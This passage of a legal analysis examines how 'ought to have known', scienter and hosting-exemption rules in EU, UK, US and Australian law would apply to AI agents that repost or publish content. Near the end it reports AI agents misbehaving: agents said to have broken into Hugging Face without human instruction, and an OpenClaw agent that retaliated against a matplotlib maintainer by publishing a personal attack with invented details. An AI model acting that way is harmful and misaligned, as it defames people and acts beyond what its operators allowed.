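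Bloomberg Law's *Bloomberg LP Fined $5.6 Million in French Case Over Hoax Release* (2019) reported that Bloomberg described itself as "one of the victims of a sophisticated hoax". Supported by several press organisations, Bloomberg argued that the regulation did not allow a fine for an honest mistake. Article 21 requires courts to take account of press freedom and journalists' professional codes, unless the publisher profits from the information or means to mislead the market. The court read this as protecting journalists who follow their codes, so Bloomberg's good faith was not enough because it had not followed them.

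Press groups have reason to worry about fines of this size for errors made in a minute. But the same release did not fool the news agency AFP, although five of its reporters handle 500 releases a day, according to Actu-Juridique (2017). The Court of Appeal also reduced the fine because Bloomberg began withdrawing its headlines about eight minutes after the first one, before an agent that runs every half hour would have run again.

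### Information behind a barrier

The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU. *MAR 1.8 Dissemination* (2021), from the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, gives guidance on Article 12(1)(c). Under paragraph 1.8.4, if a normal and reasonable person would have known, or ought to have known, in all the circumstances that information was false, that indicates that the person who spread it knew or ought to have known too, though a court could still find otherwise.

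Paragraph 1.8.5 deals with organisations that keep information in separate compartments. Banks do this to stop confidential information, such as news of a client's takeover, from reaching their traders. If the people responsible for publishing could have discovered the falsehood only by seeing information behind an effective barrier, this indicates that the publisher did not know of it and could not reasonably have been expected to.

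This rule could apply naturally to agents. Suppose a bank runs one agent that works on takeovers and another that posts market commentary. The takeover files show that a bid has collapsed, and the commentary agent reposts a rumour that the bid is going ahead. If the commentary agent's permissions actually prevent it from opening those files, their contents should not count against the bank.

However, the barrier has to work. If both agents save notes to a shared memory, a routine search by the commentary agent could return the takeover team's notes, whatever its file permissions are. A memory file that the agent could have opened is not behind a barrier just because the agent didn't open it, and neither is an instruction that dropped out of its context window during a long session. Because of the word "only", the bank also could not rely on the barrier if the company had announced the collapse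 on its website, since the agent could have found out without crossing it.

An operator might try to exploit the rule by storing complaints where its publishing agent can't read them. A bank has a legal reason to keep takeover files from its commentators, but it's hard to think of a good reason to keep complaints from the agent they concern. A court might well see that partition as wilful blindness. A specification could require operators to record why each partition exists and to keep access logs showing that it worked.

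### The Australian offence

Section 1041E of Australia's Corporations Act applies a similar test in criminal law. It covers anyone who makes a statement or disseminates information that is false in a material particular or materially misleading, and that is likely to affect a price or induce people to trade. The offence requires that the person knew or "ought reasonably to have known" that it was false or misleading, or did not care whether it was true. Prosecutors need not prove that the person foresaw the effect on the market. Investors who lose money can also sue.

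Article 12(1)(c) has no direct equivalent to section 1041E's words about not caring. An operator who sets an account to repost every headline that mentions a mining company, without any check, arguably does not care whether a given headline is true. That would be a new argument, and the operator might answer that they did care and trusted the sources. Section 1041E would still apply if that trust was unreasonable. The Act's special defence for publishers would not help, because it covers only advertisements.

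The best-known prosecution involved a deliberate hoax. In January 2013, the anti-coal activist Jonathan Moylan doctored a press release so that the bank ANZ appeared to be withdrawing a A$1.2 billion loan from a Whitehaven coal project. Batten, in *Whitehaven hoaxer pleads guilty*, reported that Moylan admitted breaching section 1041E. According to World Coal's *Suspended sentence for anti-coal activist*, the release carried ANZ's logo, a lookalike email address and the name of a real ANZ spokesman, and several news outlets believed it. Whitehaven lost A$300 million in market value. The court sentenced Moylan to a year and eight months but released him immediately on condition of good behaviour. Prosecutors did not charge the outlets, although the words "ought reasonably to have known" could have applied to them.

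### The American requirement of scienter

In the United States, the main prohibition on securities fraud is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 10b-5. The leading case on fault, *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), involved a "should have known" claim. The president of a small brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into accounts that did not exist, and he hid the fraud by forbidding anyone else to open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. The Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5. Such a claim requires scienter, which the Court described as intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud.

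The Court left open whether recklessness could count, and most lower courts have since held that it can. A widely used definition, from the appeal court decision *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), requires an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors. The defendant must have known of the danger, or it must have been "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it". This is much narrower than "ought to have known", because a court uses the obviousness of the danger as evidence that the defendant saw it, whereas the European test can apply to someone who plainly missed it.

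Passing on another person's lie can also break the rule. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the maker of a statement can be liable under the part of Rule 10b-5 that prohibits making false statements. It defined the maker as the person or entity "with ultimate authority over the statement" (quoted in White & Case). In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), a banker had emailed investors two messages that greatly overstated a company's assets. He had copied his boss's words and sent them with intent to defraud (Jones Day 2019). The Court held him liable under the parts of the rule that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices.

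Under *Lorenzo*, a person who spreads a false statement can be liable even if somebody else wrote it, but Gibson Dunn (2019) describe the holding as limited to knowing dissemination with intent to defraud. An operator who uses an agent to spread a story they know is false cannot defend themselves by saying that the agent found it elsewhere. *Lorenzo* does not help the SEC much if the operator believed the story or never saw it.

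### Where American law accepts negligence

American law is stricter about people who sell securities. *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) concerned a brokerage manager who failed to stop his salesmen from making false claims about a lawn-care company, even after the company's lawyer told him the claims were false. The Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but that negligence is enough under section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act of 1933. Those provisions apply to the offer or sale of securities. The first prohibits obtaining money through untrue statements, and the second prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. A brokerage whose agent promotes shares to customers could easily fall within these rules, but an ordinary news account would not.

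The Securities Act also applies a version of "should have known" to the documents used to sell new shares and bonds. Under section 12(a)(2), a seller who uses a misleading prospectus escapes liability by proving that they did not know of the error and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. Section 11 makes banks that underwrite an offering liable for errors in the registration statement unless they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was accurate. They need not investigate parts that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, unless they had reasonable grounds to think those parts were wrong.

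*WorldCom* (2004), a decision of a federal court in New York, addressed how far banks could rely on an auditor. The telephone company WorldCom had sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 and hidden some of its costs by recording them as investments. The banks pointed to the auditor's approval, but investors argued that WorldCom's costs were suspiciously low as a share of revenue compared with those of AT&T and Sprint. Judge Denise Cote held that a jury could treat this as a warning sign requiring further investigation, and the banks settled.

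An agent could apply the same rule to any source it trusts. It may repeat an audited figure or a report from a good news agency without redoing the work, but if a figure is far outside the normal range for similar companies, the agent should check it first. It should only have to make comparisons that a reasonable publisher would make. A town news account shouldn't be expected to analyse a telephone company's costs before mentioning its results, because it doesn't have the weeks of time or the millions in fees that underwriters have.

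### When a link adopts someone else's statement

A publishing agent often links to a statement instead of repeating it. Under SEC guidance from 2008, a company can become responsible for outside information that it links to from its website by helping to prepare the information, which lawyers call entanglement, or by explicitly or implicitly endorsing or approving it, which is called adoption. The SEC looks at what the company says about the link, whether investors might confuse the outside material with the company's own, and how the page presents the link. A disclaimer does not automatically prevent adoption.

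A company can imply that it approves of content by choosing to link to it. If twelve analysts have written about a company and its account links only to the two who recommend buying, readers may reasonably conclude that the company agrees with them. An agent that picks links for a company can produce this pattern without anyone choosing it, for example because favourable reports get more clicks. FINRA, which supervises American brokerages, went further in 2017 and told its members that they adopt specific content when they share or link to it.

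A bare link to the brickworks rumour would be weak evidence that the town account had adopted it, while "Worrying news" above the link would be better evidence. Adoption only determines whose statement it is, so someone suing under Rule 10b-5 must still prove scienter.

### The United Airlines story of 2008

In December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that United Airlines' parent company, UAL, had filed for bankruptcy. UAL left bankruptcy in 2006, but the story stayed in the online archive of a sister paper, the *South Florida Sun-Sentinel*. Very early on Sunday 7 September 2008, when the site had few readers, a single visit put the story on a list of popular business stories.

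The page showed that day's date at the top, and the article had no date of its own. The newspaper was in the best position to prevent the error because its archive held the true date. Under an "ought to have known" test, it would have had to explain why its software displayed a new date above an old story. Rule 10b-5 would not have applied because the newspaper did not intend to deceive.

Google's crawler found the link at 1:36 a.m. Eastern time, and Google News listed the story as new. The date it had was misleading, but no other news organisation was reporting the airline's bankruptcy, and a cautious system would have waited for that reason. It's less clear that a reasonable search company in 2008 would have built such a system, so I would not be confident of a breach even under the European test, and there was again no scienter.

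On Monday morning, a researcher at Income Securities Advisors, a Florida research firm, found the article while searching for recent bankruptcies. The firm sent a summary to Bloomberg terminal users shortly before 11 a.m. The stock fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes before Nasdaq halted trading. UAL denied the story, and the shares closed at $10.92, about 11% below Friday's price.

The research firm is the most likely to have breached a "should have known" standard. Its researcher had the full article, and the Tribune Company later said that details in it would have shown a reader it was about 2002. More than a day had passed with no other coverage, and a call to the airline would have confirmed that the news was old. Rule 10b-5 would still have been a poor basis for a claim. Overlooking the story's age was careless, but a claimant would have had to show a danger so obvious that the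 researcher must have seen it. Section 17(a) would not have helped either, because the firm was not selling UAL shares. Bloomberg has a better argument here than it had over Vinci, because its terminals carried the summary as another firm's material.

### The tariff headline of 2025

At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April 2025, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether the administration would consider pausing its new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Shortly after 10 a.m., accounts on X began reporting that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China.

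The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that the index gained $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18. By 10:41, after the White House denied the story, it had lost $2.5 trillion. It closed down 0.2%.

*Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) and NBC News traced how the headline spread. The table applies the two standards to each step, assuming the European rule covered the affected instruments.

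| Time | Who relayed it | What they had | "Ought to have known" | Scienter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,000 followers | A headline it later attributed to trading desks | Probably breached, since the interview was public and did not contain the claim | Only if the owner invented the claim or ignored an obvious danger that it was false |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News | Another account's post and a rising market | Probably breached | Doubtful, because the owner seems to have believed it |
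| About 10:14 | CNBC, a business news channel | The circulating headline and a rally to explain | Probably breached by the on-screen banner, less clearly by the anchors' remarks | Doubtful, although an anchor had noted that the source was unclear |
| 10:20 | Reuters, a news agency | CNBC's report | Arguable, since CNBC is reputable but had not confirmed the claim | Almost certainly not breached |

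Czopek reports that the people behind Walter Bloomberg told *The Wall Street Journal* they judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving. But the market may have been moving because traders had seen the same headline. A price rise shows that people believe something or expect others to, and an agent should never count it, or the many copies of a claim, as confirmation. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) describes dozens of accounts with paid verification badges resharing the claim, and none of them added evidence.

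At 10:14, the markets website ForexLive published an article warning that the headline was everywhere but its source was unclear. ForexLive had no more information or time than the other publishers, so its article is useful evidence of what a reasonable publisher could have done. It also shows that a publisher can report a rumour without endorsing it. A caveat may be less effective if the readers are machines. NBC News points out that many investors use software to scan headlines for signals to buy or sell, and such software could easily miss a caveat in the second paragraph.

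Reuters has the best defence of the four. It named its source and relied on an established broadcaster, much as a newspaper relies on a wire service. But CNBC's anchors had been saying they did not know where the claim came from. An agent that reads only the banner misses that doubt, so an agent relaying a broadcast should at least read the transcript around the claim.

The owner of Hammer Capital said publicly that they had traded on the swing. In Europe, they could therefore lose the protection for journalism in Article 21, which does not cover people who profit from the information they spread. An operator whose publishing agent shares a budget with a trading agent should expect the same difficulty.

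Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. That would not have excused anyone who had carelessly published the headline, because it attributed to Hassett a statement he had not made, and the test applies to what a publisher should have known at the time. A later section discusses how much delay a check justifies when trillions of dollars are moving.

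### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have so far said more about supervising agents than about fault. FINRA's annual report of December 2025 covered AI agents for the first time. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, lists among FINRA's concerns that agents may act without human validation and exceed their authority. For generative AI generally, FINRA suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used. Such logs would also help a court establish what information an agent had at 10:13. *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission plans guidance that will keep humans accountable throughout an agent's work.

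Enforcement has concentrated on people who use AI to deceive. *筑牢资本市场AI应用的安全防线有赖多方合力* (吴, 2026) describes a case in which the securities regulator in Sichuan, China, punished an investor who had used AI to fabricate articles about the production of soda ash, an industrial chemical. He made 85,000 yuan trading soda ash futures while the articles circulated, and paid 485,000 yuan in confiscated profit and fines. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has said its lawyers are looking for frauds that use AI to dupe social media users. The existing rules can handle cases like these because a person meant to deceive.

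In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the securities lawyer Joseph Hall asked what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime, a question he says regulators may have to face. For false information, Article 12(1)(c) already provides an answer, because a court can find that an operator ought to have known the information was false without finding intent. The SEC has no equivalent for ordinary publishers. If an agent revived the United Airlines story because its operator was careless, Rule 10b-5 would not apply, since it requires more than carelessness, and section 17(a) would probably not apply either.

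## The standard for passing on other people's content

Newspapers and headline services choose each item they publish, while a video site or discussion forum stores whatever its users upload, usually before anyone at the company has seen it. The law is more lenient towards these sites, which lawyers call hosts. In Europe, and in American copyright law, a host is generally protected until it learns of a particular unlawful item or of facts that make one obvious. Another American statute often protects it even then. An agent that mostly forwards other people's posts would get the same leniency if it is enough like a host.

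### Why hosts do not have to look

*Smith v. California* (1959) gives the classic reason for not punishing distributors over content they don't know about. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for keeping an obscene book in the shop, even if they didn't know what was in it. The US Supreme Court struck it down because a bookseller facing that risk would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books along with obscene ones.

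A 1995 New York court ruling added another reason. The online service Prodigy had screened its bulletin boards to keep them suitable for families, so the court treated it as the publisher of an anonymous post accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Its rival CompuServe, which had not reviewed the disputed material, had won a similar case four years earlier. After the two rulings, a host that wanted to avoid liability was better off not reviewing the material it carried.

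Legislators responded by tying a host's responsibility to particular items. Under American copyright law, a host can keep its protection from liability without monitoring its service, and Article 8 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits any general duty to monitor. The digital rights group EFF argues that these protections exist to benefit users, because a host liable for everything will filter what people say and remove lawful posts.

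Narrower duties are still possible. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, explains that European courts may order a host to remove specific content a court has identified, because automated tools can find it without requiring the host to assess everything it stores. An instruction never to repeat one accusation about the treasurer would be such a duty.

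The case against general monitoring is much weaker for an agent that picks what it forwards. The bookseller had a shop full of books he had never read, but the town account processes the text of each post before reposting it, so a duty to check its reposts would apply only to items it had already examined. It could also cut its output from 500 posts a day to 50 if it couldn't check them all.

### Obvious infringement in American copyright law

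Section 512(c) of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, protects a company from damages when its users store infringing material on its service. The company loses this protection if it knows that specific material infringes, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, and does not remove the material promptly. It must also act promptly on a valid notice from the copyright owner.

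In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), an appeal court decided how specific this awareness has to be. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75 to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material, but the court held that this general awareness was not enough. A host has actual knowledge if it knows of a specific infringement, and "red flag" knowledge if it is aware of facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court sent the case back because the founders had discussed particular clips by email, but YouTube won again in the lower court and the parties later settled.

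Red flag knowledge is close to "reason to know", except that the conclusion has to be obvious, not just reasonable. The old mayor's name would probably make it obvious that the post about the treasurer was old, but not that the charge had been dropped.

*Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2016) made red flag knowledge even harder to prove. Employees of the video site Vimeo had watched users' videos that contained well-known songs. The same appeal court held that this did not prove red flag knowledge, even if a video contained all or nearly all of a recognisable song. The employee might have been checking something else or might not have known the song, and could not be expected to know whether the uploader had a licence or a fair use defence. Vimeo won again in 2025, although its staff had liked or promoted some of the videos.

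An agent would have fewer of these excuses. A language model can often identify a song from a few lines of its lyrics and can explain fair use law, though it usually cannot determine whether the uploader had a licence.

Section 512(c) would give a defence to the platform hosting the town account but not to the account's operator, because it covers material that a company stores at the direction of its users. If the agent copies a photographer's picture into its own post, the operator may have infringed copyright directly, and direct infringement does not depend on knowledge.

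### Knowledge without intent

In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* made knowledge less important to a company's liability for its customers' infringement. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices over roughly two years that linked subscribers' connections to piracy. According to Sony, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

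The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

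Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had made the 1998 law's protection for internet providers obsolete. In her view, a provider would now face no liability even if a new customer told it that a competitor had cut him off because of years of piracy. The majority answered that the law only created defences and did not make anyone liable.

*Cox* offers little help to an operator whose agent posts infringing material. Cox supplied internet connections and could not see which person in a household or coffee shop was using them, whereas the agent makes the copy itself. The ruling helps developers more. A developer that sells a general-purpose model knows that some operators will use it to repost pirated work, but under *Cox* that knowledge alone would probably not make the developer liable for contributing to their infringement. But the decision interprets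 copyright law, so it does not protect a developer accused of negligently building a model that defames people.

### The diligent operator in European law

Article 6 of the DSA covers illegal content of every kind, including defamation. A host is exempt from liability for what its users store unless it has actual knowledge that the content is illegal. If someone claims damages, the host can also lose the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. In either case, it keeps the exemption if it promptly removes the content. The wording is almost unchanged from Article 14 of the 2000 e-Commerce Directive.

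In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the leading decision on awareness, the cosmetics company complained about counterfeit and unauthorised goods on the auction site. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a host loses its exemption from damages if it was aware of facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have realised" that the offers were unlawful, as IPKat's *L'Oréal v eBay Part II* (2011) reported. Despite its wording, this test is closer to "reason to know" than to "should have known", because a diligent operator does not have to look for more facts.

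A complaint can supply those facts. Stanford's WILMap summary, *L'Oréal SA and Others v. eBay International AG and Others*, notes that a notice can create awareness if it is "sufficiently detailed and adequately substantiated". Article 16 of the DSA turned this into a procedure by requiring hosts to give people an easy electronic way to report content. A report should state where the item is and why it is illegal. A report gives the host knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

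If the treasurer sends the platform a link to the repost and a letter from the prosecutor confirming that the case is closed, that probably meets the test. A message saying only "this is libel, delete it" probably doesn't. Article 16 applies to the platform rather than to the town account, but its test would be a sensible threshold in an agent's specification. A complaint that meets it should stop the agent from repeating the claim until a person has looked at it, and a vaguer one should at least make the agent search.

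### The ruling of 16 June 2026

A company can claim the hosting exemption only if its role is neutral. Under *L'Oréal*, a marketplace that promotes particular offers or helps sellers present them better plays an active role and cannot claim the exemption for those offers. In June 2026, the court extended this reasoning to software that chooses what to publish.

Coyote System runs a French driving app whose users report roadside police checks. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* describes how its algorithm combines users' reports, filters out those it can't confirm, and generates traffic information that it sends to other drivers. Coyote challenged a French rule that lets the authorities temporarily stop such apps from revealing certain checks, arguing that the rule would force a neutral host to monitor its users.

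The court held that a host must neither know nor control the information it stores. An operator has control if its algorithm goes beyond sorting and indexing and determines, in the interest of the operator or its service, "under what conditions ..." information goes out. It doesn't matter whether anyone at the company has seen the information. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), an operator with this control also loses the protection against general monitoring duties. The court left the French judges to decide whether Coyote had such control.

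The town account's agent does much the same as Coyote's software. It collects posts from many people, discards most, and sends the rest to followers in a form that suits the account. If a French court finds that Coyote controlled its users' reports, an operator would find it hard to deny controlling what its agent reposts.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* suggests that any automatic recommendation or moderation system may end the exemption. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* interprets the ruling more narrowly, because the court cited its own 2021 decision that YouTube could recommend videos and remain a host. As Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) points out, the court interpreted the 2000 directive rather than the DSA, although the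 two laws describe a neutral role in similar terms.

EFF argues that the ruling is wrong because every host has some control over its users' posts, so the exemption would mean little if such control were enough to lose it. EFF would instead base the test on who controls the information itself and makes it their own. This objection is strong for a social network that ranks millions of posts. It is weaker for a publishing agent, because an account that picks out one post and presents it to its followers as news comes close to making that post its own.

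### When software reads the content

A month later, in *Multimedia platforms* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered knowledge rather than control. Italian law prohibits promoting gambling, and Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that did so. According to the judgment, before Google agreed to share advertising revenue with the videos' creator, it had reviewed the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions.

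The court held that this review gave Google specific knowledge of the essential content, whether people or software had carried it out. Google "could not reasonably have been unaware" that the channels were about gambling, subject to the Italian court's verification. Under the full judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), a host does not lose its exemption by screening generally for illegal content, discovering an illegal video by chance, or hearing about one from somebody else. In the last two cases, the host still has to remove the content promptly.

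This weakens an operator's argument that only the software read the post. The court was willing to treat a company as knowing what its automated review had covered, and an agent has to process an item to select it. Prodigy's problem returns in a milder form, because a host can still protect itself by reviewing less. A publishing agent can't do that unless it reposts items without processing them, which would be worse.

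EFF objects that the court treated checking a creator's eligibility as knowing that specific content was illegal. That inference was small in the Italian case, because where gambling advertisements are banned, a channel's focus on gambling is a strong sign that its content is illegal. It would be much larger in the treasurer's case, because someone reviewing the post would see an accusation of theft but couldn't tell from the post that it was out of date.

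An operator who loses the exemption is liable only if the claimant proves a case under ordinary national law, as Dreyfus and Matheson both stress. The exemption is unlikely to cover anything the agent composes. Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, argues that Article 6 does not directly apply to generated text because users did not provide it for storage. Feng would still apply the approach used for hosts to companies that offer such systems to the public. Their duties would usually begin when they receive a notice, but riskier uses would require active monitoring.

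### Inferring what a bot's controller knew

Section 192 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, sets the test platforms must use to decide whether content is illegal when they carry out their duties under the Act. They must consider all relevant information that is "reasonably available" to them. The test covers judgements by both people and automated systems, and what counts as reasonably available depends partly on which of these makes the judgement and on the platform's size and capacity. If the information gives reasonable grounds to infer that content is illegal, the platform must treat it as illegal.

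The inference has to cover every element of a criminal offence, including the offender's state of mind, and there must be no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. This threshold is lower than the American one, because an inference can be reasonable without being obvious. It may also require more information. An account's history and earlier complaints about it are surely available to the platform that hosts it, but it is less clear whether web search results are.

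State of mind is a problem when the author is a program, so section 192(7) requires platforms to consider the conduct and state of mind of the person presumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if the platform knows enough about them. Under the same Act, it is an offence to send a message one knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending it to cause non-trivial harm to someone likely to see it. For the accusation against the treasurer, the platform would ask whether the person it assumes is in charge of the town account knew the accusation was false, just as it would ask about a person who had posted it themselves.

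The clause works well for a simple bot that repeats messages its owner wrote, because the owner knows what they say, but it works badly for an agent that chose the post while its operator was asleep. An assumed controller who has never seen the post doesn't know it is false, so the platform would have no grounds to treat the post as this offence. That might change if the account had posted the accusation ten times and been corrected each time, since a platform could reasonably infer that somebody running the account had noticed by then.

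Section 192 governs the platform's decision and does not make the controller guilty of anything. It also doesn't cover most of what the treasurer would complain about, because defamation is not a crime in the UK. It is still a useful model for a specification, because an agent also has to judge content from the information reasonably available to it, and its capacity should affect how much information counts as reasonably available. But a specification shouldn't copy the bot clause. If an agent's duties depended on what an imagined controller knew, an operator could reduce those duties by paying less attention.

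### Section 230 and the retweet

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often makes all these tests irrelevant. Congress passed it in 1996, partly to reverse the Prodigy decision. It bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protects a service even after it has been told that a post is false. The exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property, which is why copyright has its own rules.

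The word "user" in Section 230 matters most for agents that publish. *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022) began when a student hacked a New Hampshire school's website and altered a teacher's page to make sexual claims about her. Another student tweeted a picture of the page, and several others retweeted it. The teacher sued the retweeters for defamation. The state's highest court held that Section 230 protected them because they were users passing on someone else's information. No known court decision applies this to an agent, but an agent's operator is also a person using an online service, and the statute does not require users to post the content personally.

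Operators can also do some editing. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the editor of an email newsletter about museum security received an email claiming that a lawyer owned paintings looted by the Nazis. He made small changes to the wording and sent it to his subscribers. The appeal court held that selecting and lightly editing the email did not make him its author. However, it sent the case back because the sender said he had never meant the email for publication. Section 230 would protect the editor only if he could reasonably have thought it was sent to him for publication. An agent with access to its operator's inbox should therefore not treat private messages as material it can repost.

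An agent that rewrites content runs a greater risk of liability. Section 230 does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. Under the widely followed decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website is partly responsible when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. If the agent's summary presents an old charge as new, the agent created the false part. Even the repost with "Worrying news" could lose protection, because the added words help make the old charge look new.

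Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms when they recommend other people's content. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not bar a claim over the death of a ten-year-old girl after the app recommended videos of a choking challenge. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that sorting content with an algorithm is part of publishing and is protected. An operator whose agent only upvotes and recommends could therefore win or lose depending on where in the country it is sued.

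In December 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the protection two years after becoming law. An operator writing rules for an agent that will run for several years shouldn't assume that the protection will last.

### Fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 applies a "should have known" standard to one kind of forwarded material. A business may not spread a testimonial about itself or its products that it knew or should have known was fake. A testimonial is fake if the customer does not exist, never used the product, or has misrepresented their experience. The rule applies the same test to buying reviews, and to buying followers or views to exaggerate a business's influence for commercial purposes. To obtain penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, the Commission must also show that the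 business knew its conduct was prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly implied it knew.

The rule exempts a business that merely hosts customers' reviews. Suppose a shop's website displays every review it receives, and an agent picks the best ones to post on the shop's social media account. The shop is only hosting the reviews on its website, but the agent's posts use them as advertising, so the shop could be liable if the agent posts a fake one. The agent should look for warning signs, such as a review dated before the product went on sale or the same sentence under six names. It can also check the reviewer's name against the shop's order records, which few other publishers can do.

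If the agent writes a review itself and attributes it to an invented customer, the rule prohibits this without any "should have known" test.

### Host, editor or user

An agent that selects and reads every item it forwards doesn't fit neatly into any of these laws. The benefit of each legal classification to its operator depends on the country.

| If the law treats the agent's operator as | United States | European Union |
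|---|---|---|
| A host | Section 230 blocks most claims, and section 512(c) limits copyright damages | Exempt until it knows of illegal content or, for damages, of facts that make it apparent |
| An editor | Section 230 still covers selection and light editing | No exemption, so ordinary national law applies |
| A user | Section 230 covers unchanged reposts, but not direct copyright infringement | No exemption, so ordinary national law applies |

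The argument for treating an agent as a host is strongest when the agent runs a noticeboard. Suppose the town account's operator adds a page where residents can post notices, and the agent removes spam, sorts the notices by subject and shows them all in date order. The agent processes every word, but so does the screening software that the court in the Italian case said a host may use. Article 7 of the DSA also protects hosts that search for illegal content in good faith. It would be perverse if the operator were safer with no screening at all. The argument no longer applies once the agent starts choosing which notices to feature, and it never applied to the town account's reposts, because nobody asked the account to store them.

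A newspaper's letters page is the best comparison for an editor. The editor doesn't write the letters, but reads them all, prints a few, and can leave out any letter without doing more than disappointing its writer. Readers assume that somebody has judged the printed letters worth publishing. All of this is true of the town account. Its operator might object that a newspaper has lawyers and staff, while the operator has a cheap subscription and a day job. That is a fair argument for expecting less checking than a newspaper would do, but not for waiting until someone complains before doing any.

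The operator's best argument for counting as a user is equal treatment. If a neighbour reposts the accusation by hand, the treasurer suffers the same kind of harm, and *Banaian* protects the neighbour. It seems arbitrary to hold the operator liable for doing the same thing with software. Section 230's text supports this argument, and an American court might well accept it. But *Banaian* rests on what Congress wrote rather than on a finding that retweeting is careful, so it gives no guidance on how an agent should behave. An agent can also repost far more than a neighbour who shares a few things a week, because it can run all night from a hundred accounts.

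The editor is the most useful model for a specification, because an agent that has processed an item and chosen it from many others is well placed to notice what is wrong with it. The agent can still be a host for part of its work. Dreyfus recommends classifying a platform feature by feature, and an operator could do the same by giving the agent separate rules for the residents' page and for the account's own posts. On the page, the agent would act on complaints and obvious signs of illegality. Before reposting a notice from the page to the account's 4,000 followers, the agent would have to check the notice like any other post.

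## Whose knowledge counts, and whose abilities set the bar

All these laws require a court to determine what somebody knew or should have known. When an agent publishes by itself, the relevant facts may be spread across its context window, its operator's inbox and several companies' servers. The court therefore has to decide first whose knowledge to examine, and then how much that person or program should have noticed. The MJ Rathbun case of February 2026 raises both problems.

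### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which proposed changes enter the code of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. He explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents had been flooding the project with poor proposals, so it required every proposal to involve a person who understood the change. An account called MJ Rathbun then proposed a minor speed improvement. The account was answering a request that the project had labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison's blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the proposal.

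The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. On 11 February it published a 1,100-word post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and of acting out of insecurity to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Records of its activity, which Shambaugh analysed on The Shamblog, show that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in.

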